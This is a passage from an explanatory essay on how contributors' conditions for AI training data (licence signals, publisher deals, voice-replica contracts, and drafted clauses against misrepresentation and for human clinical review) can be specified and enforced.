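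Some licence labels were false from the start. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an open-source licence that no author had granted. In *Don't Trust the Label*, 62.3 per cent of the chains pass through at least one item with no declared licence, and most of those items are given a definite label further along. The audits cover popular, public models whose makers disclosed their training data. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face come with that disclosure, and nobody knows whether the makers of the rest follow licence conditions better or worse.

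### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In 2019 Duke University and Microsoft each withdrew a dataset that researchers had used to train systems for recognising people. Duke's contained footage of students on its campus, and Microsoft's, MS-Celeb-1M, contained millions of photographs from the web. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan traced what happened next by analysing nearly 1,000 papers that cited either dataset or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild.

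Withdrawing the collections had little effect. Other researchers had already made cleaned or extended versions, which stayed online, and people kept publishing research with them. Microsoft had released its photographs for non-commercial research only, but developers used licences that allowed commercial use when they shared face recognition models trained on the photographs. The restriction was lost between data and model, the same step where the Queen's University team later measured such losses.

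Two more collections, MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces, disappeared after investigations, according to *Large image datasets* (2020). The paper attributes this to the common mistake of treating a Creative Commons licence on a photograph as consent to training. The licence covers the photographer's copyright, but the person in the picture may never have agreed to anything, in which case she set no conditions for developers to keep.

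### Signals that say more than yes or no

A robots.txt file can only allow or disallow a program's access. Several groups are developing signals that could also state terms, and their projects are at different stages.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is drafting a shared vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft dated 19 August, defines two uses, training a generative model and search, and a website can answer yes or no to each. If two statements about the same file conflict, the no applies. The IETF group working on it had aimed to have a proposed standard by August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, but the draft states that its contents do not yet reflect a consensus. The standard would not oblige anyone to comply, and at a meeting in March the group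 repeated that it was not creating any technical means of enforcement.

The draft allows later extensions to attach conditions, but software must ignore any extension it doesn't recognise. An older crawler would therefore treat "yes, with credit" as a plain yes. Writing "no, except with credit" would be safer, because software that ignored the exception would treat it as a refusal.

Creative Commons designed its CC signals in 2025 to build on this vocabulary. The steward of a large collection could choose one of four combinations. All four included credit, which at a minimum meant citing the dataset, and linking to it where the system retrieved the material to answer a question. The steward could ask for credit alone or add one further demand: support for the collection, support for the wider commons, or an open AI system. Contributions were to be in proportion to the developer's use and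 means, and Creative Commons warned stewards not to treat them as a business model.

Creative Commons then changed its mind about relying on goodwill. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that the people it consulted said bluntly that signals without enforcement would not shift power. In May, Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) made attribution a requirement instead of a preference. It also announced research on a legally enforceable tool that would let libraries, archives and similar bodies set terms for bulk users of their collections, with public interest uses exempt. Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (2025) had already described trials on Mozilla's data-sharing platform. None of this is in general use. Harris (2026), in *Advancing CC Signals*, reported on 16 November that the project was preparing for its first public tests in 2027. Hollich (2026), in *AI, Copyright,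 and the Commons*, a Creative Commons presentation, advises people against choosing a stricter version of the ordinary licences to keep AI out, because it does little to stop AI developers and hinders human readers.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a website publish its terms in a file that software can read. The terms can allow or forbid search, training, or the use of a page in an AI answer, distinguish commercial from non-commercial users, and set a price per visit or per use. Creative Commons contributed an option for supporting the commons. A coalition of publishers and web companies, including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, backed RSL's launch in September 2025 and finished version 1.0 that December. Cloudflare and other network companies said they would help block crawlers without a licence, but no major AI developer had publicly agreed to follow the terms when version 1.0 appeared.

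| A contributor's condition | IETF draft | CC signals, 2025 version | RSL 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of generative models | Yes | No, it sets terms for use | Yes |
| Credit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payment or other support | No | Yes | Yes |
| Non-commercial users only | No | No | Yes |
| An open AI system | No | Yes | No standard term |
| No imitation of her voice | No | No | No standard term |
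| A person reviews each decision | No | No | No standard term |

Neither of Joan's conditions has a code in any of them, just as neither has one in the Data Use Ontology.

Ignoring one of these signals may infringe copyright in the EU, but not in the United States if training is fair use. Cloudflare can penalize bots without going to court. It now lets sites state whether a bot must store nothing, may quote and link, or may reproduce a page in full, and a bot that abuses the setting loses its verified status across Cloudflare's network. Losing that status might worry a company with a well-known crawler, but not a company whose crawler never identifies itself.

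### Licences that publishers negotiate

A few contributors own enough data to negotiate contracts with developers that set conditions on its use, which the signals do not yet secure. Most of these contracts are secret, but some terms are public.

Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, told investors in May 2024 that its agreement with Microsoft limited verbatim extracts and recognised the importance of detailed citations. Later that year, HarperCollins made a deal with an AI company, reportedly also Microsoft. According to the Authors Guild, the deal lasts three years and limits the model's output to 200 consecutive words or 5 per cent of a book. HarperCollins included a title only if its author agreed, and offered $5,000 a book, shared equally between publisher and author. This is close to the conditional consent that the writers interviewed by Gero and colleagues wanted,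 and it let each author choose whether to accept terms that only an institution could have obtained.

The limit on duration is the weaker of the two terms because it doesn't affect models the developer has already trained, unless the contract also requires the developer to retire them.

Reddit says it also passes on its users' decisions. In its June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic, it described a system that tells licensees such as Google and OpenAI when a user deletes a post, so that they can delete it too. It accused Anthropic of taking posts without accepting any such duty. Reddit has an interest in making its paying customers look responsible, but this is one of the few public examples of a contributor's later choice being passed on to licensees under a contract.

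There is little evidence that developers keep these terms. Limits on output are the easiest to check, since a publisher can ask the model for a passage and see what it produces. In January 2025, music publishers suing Anthropic obtained a similar limit without a licence when the company agreed, with the court's approval, to keep the filters that stop its models from reproducing song lyrics and to respond when the publishers report a failure. A publisher has to rely on the developer's records to find out whether its books went into a second model, or whether the developer deleted its copy when the contract ended.

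The best outside test looked at whether AI tools credit their sources correctly. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. Across 1,600 queries they were wrong more than 60 per cent of the time, and a licensing deal with the publisher did not guarantee a correct citation. This doesn't prove that anyone broke a contract, because a developer may have promised to link to a newspaper's articles without promising that the links would be correct. The public can't read the clause to check.

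## Two conditions tested: no misrepresentation and human review

Joan's conditions are vaguer than a publisher's limit on how many words can be quoted. Her archive would have to turn them into clauses that specify exactly what a developer must do and let someone else check whether it has done so.

### Four ways to misrepresent someone

The condition "no model may misrepresent me" could cover at least four kinds of harm, and a clause that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

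The simplest kind of misrepresentation is using Joan's voice to say words she never said. If someone uses a clone of her voice to recommend a supplement, the clip is false even if the advice is sensible, because she never gave it. People who know her might recognise the voice, and software can compare it with her recordings.

A model can also attribute views to her without imitating her. For example, a chatbot might write that Joan gave up her lupus medication and felt better. Such a statement has to include her name or enough detail to identify her, so a developer can search for it. The search will also turn up other people called Joan.

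Distortion is harder to find because the words may be hers. A summary might quote what she said in her worst year as though she still felt that way. The writers Gero and colleagues interviewed had a similar fear about their early work. A text filter wouldn't catch the distortion, so somebody who has heard the whole interview has to judge. A date and a link to the recording would at least let readers check.

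The last kind is a false claim about Joan's group, such as that people with lupus exaggerate their pain. Such a claim doesn't mention her and could have come from any of millions of documents. Other people with lupus might disagree with her about which claims are false. A patients' organisation could test a model's statements about lupus before release, which would protect the group better than a right that Joan holds alone.

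### Terms that performers have won

Performers have spent several years negotiating over digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness. American video game actors have some of the most detailed terms. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, ended a nearly year-long strike with a new agreement in July 2025, TRT World reports. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's summary, *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a producer needs separate written consent for a replica, with limited exceptions, and the consent must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably specific. The agreement also covers replicas that a producer makes from older material or by prompting a generative tool with the performer's name, and the two sides negotiate the fee for these. Joan's clause should likewise protect her voice itself, wherever the developer found a recording of it.

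If the union strikes in compliance with the agreement, any consent a performer has already given is suspended until the strike ends. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* explains that members withhold their services during a strike, and that consenting to the use of a replica is one of those services. Without the suspension, a studio could keep using replicas of striking performers. The suspension applies to generating new material, so a studio can presumably keep the lines it already has.

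This is milder than the cancelling condition that Chadha describes, because it stops future use without making past use wrongful. It is also easy to apply, since everybody knows when a strike begins and ends. Joan could do the same by suspending her permission whenever a developer fails to correct a breach. But she would have less leverage than the actors, because a studio will need them for its next game.

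California's AB 2602, in effect since January 2025, targets vague contracts. According to Proskauer's *California Enacts Generative AI Law Addressing Digital Replicas of Performers*, the law makes a term allowing a digital replica unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union contract that expressly covers them.

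California's *AB 2602* excuses a contract's failure to describe a use if the use fits the contract's terms and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. New York has a similar law. *CA AB2602 AND NY S7676*, a guide from the American voice actors' association NAVA, advises that any use the contract doesn't describe needs new consent, and warns against contracts that waive this requirement in advance.

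Joan's archive could copy the requirement for a specific description, but the statute itself probably wouldn't help her. It covers contracts for personal or professional services, and she gave her interviews as a patient. It also allows a use she would hate, as long as the contract describes it clearly.

Licences for downloadable models put the duty on whoever uses the model. BigScience's behavioural-use licence for BLOOM forbids impersonating others, and forbids publishing the model's text without saying plainly that a machine wrote it. Meta's policy for its Llama models also bars impersonating people without consent or presenting output as human. Unlike performers' contracts, these terms protect people who never contributed anything. But the user makes the promise to BigScience or Meta, so the person impersonated usually can't enforce it.

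EU law now supports part of the disclosure rule. The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. A marked clip could still misrepresent Joan, but the mark could help her show that the voice isn't hers.

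### The Synthesia avatars

On paper, the London company Synthesia gave contributors almost everything they could ask for. It turns actors into avatars that read customers' scripts. By early 2023 it offered 85 avatars in 120 languages, and its terms barred customers from using them for political content, according to *Disinformation Groups Used AI to Spread Propaganda*.

Customers misused the avatars anyway. Avatars presented items for a fictional outlet called Wolf News, including one promoting closer ties between the United States and China. Others urged support for Burkina Faso's military government. In Venezuela, two avatars with synthetic American accents read false stories favourable to the government. The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023) reports that YouTube suspended five accounts that had shared such material.

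The Guardian later traced five of the people behind the avatars, according to an extract posted by the ethics blogger Currier. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup* reports that one of them, the London creative director Mark Torres, told the Guardian "I'm in shock" after seeing a clip for the first time. Another, the actor Dan Dewhirst, had appeared in the Venezuelan videos. He called for "cast iron safeguards" in a statement through the actors' union Equity, quoted in International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm, Finds His Face Used*.

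Synthesia ran the system on its own computers and received every script before an avatar spoke it, which is about the easiest setting for enforcing a condition. The ban failed partly because customers' obligation was to Synthesia, and the company enforced it after publication. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Synthesia banned the user who made the Burkina Faso videos but would not name them. An actor would therefore not have known which customer to sue.

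Semafor's *Venezuela uses AI avatars to disseminate propaganda* reports that Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, agreed that the Venezuelan videos broke the company's terms, but said when he saw a Wolf News clip that it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation". A script that praises a general may contain no false statements. Joan's clause should therefore depend on whether she approved the words, which a company can check without deciding whether they are true.

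### The ScotRail announcer

Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, recorded scripts in 2021 for the Swedish company ReadSpeaker. She says she was told the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later a friend sent her a link to "Iona", a synthetic Scottish voice on ReadSpeaker's website, and Potter was certain it was hers. In 2025 she learned from a news story that ScotRail, the publicly owned train company, was using Iona for announcements. BBC News' *'Stop using my voice'* reports that she had already been in dispute with ReadSpeaker for two years.

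ReadSpeaker maintained that it had a "very clear contract" allowing it to use synthesised voices for businesses. However, Sky News saw correspondence in which the company appeared to reassure Potter's agents that it "would never sell them (the recordings) to anybody else", according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*. Both statements could be true, because a company can sell a voice built from recordings without selling the recordings. Joan's clause needs to name the voice and the model as well as the interviews, so that nobody who gives her a similar assurance can rely on that distinction.

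Potter had no readily enforceable claim against anyone with power over the announcements. The UK's data protection regulator told her the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. ScotRail called it a dispute between the artist and its supplier. She asked for her data to be removed and offered to repay her fee, according to STV News' *Actress says ScotRail's new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission*.

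ScotRail agreed to replace the voice after people raised the matter with ministers and in the Scottish Parliament (BBC News, *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*). By December 2025 it had a new AI announcer that used the voice of one of its employees (Claridge, 2025, *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*). Potter got her voice off the trains because the government owned the operator. A private company could have waited for the complaints to stop, and removing Iona from the trains did not oblige ReadSpeaker to stop selling it.

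People with no agreement must also prove where a voice came from. Coats (2026) reports in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge refused in October 2026 to dismiss a claim by David Greene, a former NPR host, over an AI voice in Google's NotebookLM. In August, Google and Meta had asked federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others over the use of their voices to develop AI, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). A contract clause can make a voice's source easier to prove by requiring the developer to log which recordings went into each synthetic voice.

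### A clause against misrepresentation

With those failures in mind, the archive could write:

> The developer must not generate, or let a customer generate, speech in Joan's recognisable voice, under any name, unless she has approved the script. It must not present words or views as hers unless she expressed them in her interviews. Any quotation or summary must carry the interview's date and a link to the archive. These duties cover the recordings, the transcripts, and every voice or model made from them. The developer must record the source of each synthetic voice, and keep for three years a log of requests that use Joan's name or voice. Within seven days of a complaint, it must block the disputed output and give the archive the log, including the customer's identity. Her permission for new output is suspended until it has done both. The developer must impose these terms on its customers,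 and Joan may enforce them herself.

The developer's duty arises when a request uses Joan's name, voice or interviews. The developer breaches it by generating the output, so Joan need not show that anybody believed the output or that she lost money. The clause's last sentence gives her a claim against the developer, but she would still have no contract with its customers. If she knew who they were, she could use whatever other law applies to them, such as the New York statute that helped the actors suing Lovo.

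The clause leaves out false claims about people with lupus, for the reasons above. It also means that the developer has to keep a voiceprint of Joan to recognise clones of her voice, and a voiceprint is more sensitive than most of what she gave the archive. The archive could instead hold the voiceprint and check suspicious clips on request. That would protect her privacy better but catch fewer clones, because somebody would first have to suspect one.

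### What the law means by human review

Joan's archive could build on the wording of existing law, which already requires human involvement in some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for certain contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent, with tighter limits on health data. Someone whose case falls under the contract or consent exception can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

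A decision by a clinic's software can still count as "solely" automated when a nurse sees the list. Under European regulators' guidance, a token gesture isn't enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A patient could make the same argument about a ranking that the nurse always follows. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with provisions based on whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The European Commission has also proposed rewording the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law.

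*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements don't oblige anyone to check each decision. The Act comes closest to Joan's condition in its rule on remote biometric identification, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

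These duties have not started. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. AI medical devices are still classed as high-risk, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains.

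The clinic's software would have to comply from one of these dates, depending on its classification. But systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that buys the software in 2027 could use it for years without the duties applying.

Licences add little protection. BLOOM's licence forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights or create a binding obligation, and a decision about someone's place in a queue might do neither. It also bans using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, so the software company should not have used BLOOM for clinical suggestions at all.

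### How often reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who has read the notes may still miss the mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

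Later work has found a similar pattern with language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave written cases to 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI. Doctors who received language model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, also from 2025, found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and asking the model for further analysis did not restore it.

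Explanations don't reliably solve the problem either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews evidence that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. It also notes that people defer more when the answer is harder to check independently.

How carefully people review a model's work seems to depend heavily on how accurate they believe it is. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts of business briefs, 30 per cent of which contained an error. When they were told that the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. The reviewers may have been AI models, so the percentages might not apply to nurses. But if a supplier exaggerates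 its software's accuracy, a clinic's staff have the same reason to stop checking.

All these experiments planted far more errors than a good clinical product should make. Better models will harm fewer patients, but they may make review less effective, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see.

Darapaneni and colleagues set out principles for making human oversight effective. Reviewers must know that they may override the system. They also need training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, information about its confidence and limits when they decide, and an assurance that overriding it won't count against them under a productivity target. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because workload or a badly placed approval step can make it ineffective. *How to Test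 for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that checklists take little effort but may miss ineffective review, while proper tests are resource-intensive and depend on the setting.

### A clause requiring review

Joan's second condition could then read:

> Before a clinic acts on the model's suggestion about a patient, a qualified clinician must read the patient's notes and record a judgement, then see the suggestion. The clinician must be free to reject it without penalty. The clinic must log the clinician's judgement, the model's suggestion, the final decision and the time of each. Every three months, the software company must test each clinic's reviewers on practice cases that include wrong suggestions, and send the results to the developer and the archive. If a clinic does not take part, or its reviewers catch less than the agreed share of errors,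 the company must switch off its suggestions until a new test shows improvement. The developer must put these terms in every contract for clinical use, and end contracts with companies that ignore them.

The clinic must review every suggestion about a patient, including a suggested place in a queue. The software company must run tests, and the developer answers to the archive for both duties. The test results matter because a log alone can't distinguish a good clinic from a careless one. If staff accept a thousand suggestions in a row, the model may be excellent or the staff may not be reading the suggestions. Practice cases containing errors would show whether they are.

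Small clinics can learn only a limited amount from planted errors. If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they catch all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence. That rate is about 14 per cent for 20 planted errors, and getting it below 5 per cent takes a perfect score on about 60. Planted errors can also be easier to notice than real ones, so even a perfect score may overstate reviewers' performance.

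The human review clause could use up most of the time the clinic bought the software to save. If reading a patient's notes takes three minutes, a list of forty takes two hours. A narrower version would require review only of patients whom the software places low on the list, where a missed emergency does the most harm. But Joan asked for a person to review each decision, so the archive would have to ask her before accepting the narrower version. *Counting the Bandages* says that before an organisation claims some kind of decision needs no review, it should have roughly 3/*q* audited cases without an error, where *q* is the error rate it could accept. If it could accept one error in a hundred, it would need about 300 such cases.

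### The two clauses on three models

The university's model for predicting kidney damage is the best case. Suppose the archive keeps it in a secure environment and gives approved clinics hosted access. The model can't impersonate or quote Joan. It could still be less accurate for some patients with lupus than for others, which is comparable to a false claim about a group, but the institution can measure this by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients in each group. The institution also knows which clinics use the model and can run the practice tests itself. If it allowed no access from outside, as under the NIH's current restriction on sharing generative models, there would be no outside use for the review clause to govern.

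The second model is a commercial clone of Joan's voice that reads health leaflets aloud. Her original condition would have ruled it out, because a clone says things she never said. Under the drafted clause, she could allow it for scripts she has approved, and a company that runs the clone on its own computers can check every request against those scripts. This protection ends if the voice file leaks, and it doesn't cover a stranger who clones her voice from a public clip. The clone makes no decisions about patients, so the review clause doesn't apply unless a clinic connects it to software that does.

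These conditions are by far the hardest to enforce for a general-purpose language model. Its developer can block requests that use Joan's name, and block imitations of her voice if the model can speak, but it can't reliably detect a distorted version of her story with her name removed. The developer can require human review in clinical contracts, but a doctor who pastes a patient's notes into an ordinary chat account would bypass those contracts.

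| Condition | Kidney model, hosted by an institution | Voice clone, hosted by a company | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false words in Joan's voice | Cannot happen | Can be kept by checking scripts | Can be kept for a known voice, if the developer hosts the model |
| No views falsely attributed to her | Cannot happen | Can be kept by checking scripts | Partly, by filtering her name |
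| No distortion of her story | Cannot happen | Can be kept if she approves whole scripts | Mostly cannot be checked |
| No false claims about her group | Can be tested as accuracy for each group | Depends on the approved script | Can be tested in samples, but not traced to her data |
| A person reviews each decision | Can be required, logged and tested | Does not apply to reading aloud | Only for clinics with a contract that requires it |

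If the developer publishes the weights of any of these models, the entries that depend on hosting, filtering or contracts no longer hold for copies outside its control. An insurer could then run the kidney model with no clinician involved. The archive can prevent that by adding a sentence to both clauses that forbids the developer to release the weights. A developer building a model for a few dozen clinics might accept this, but one that has promised to publish its general-purpose model would have to leave Joan's interviews out.
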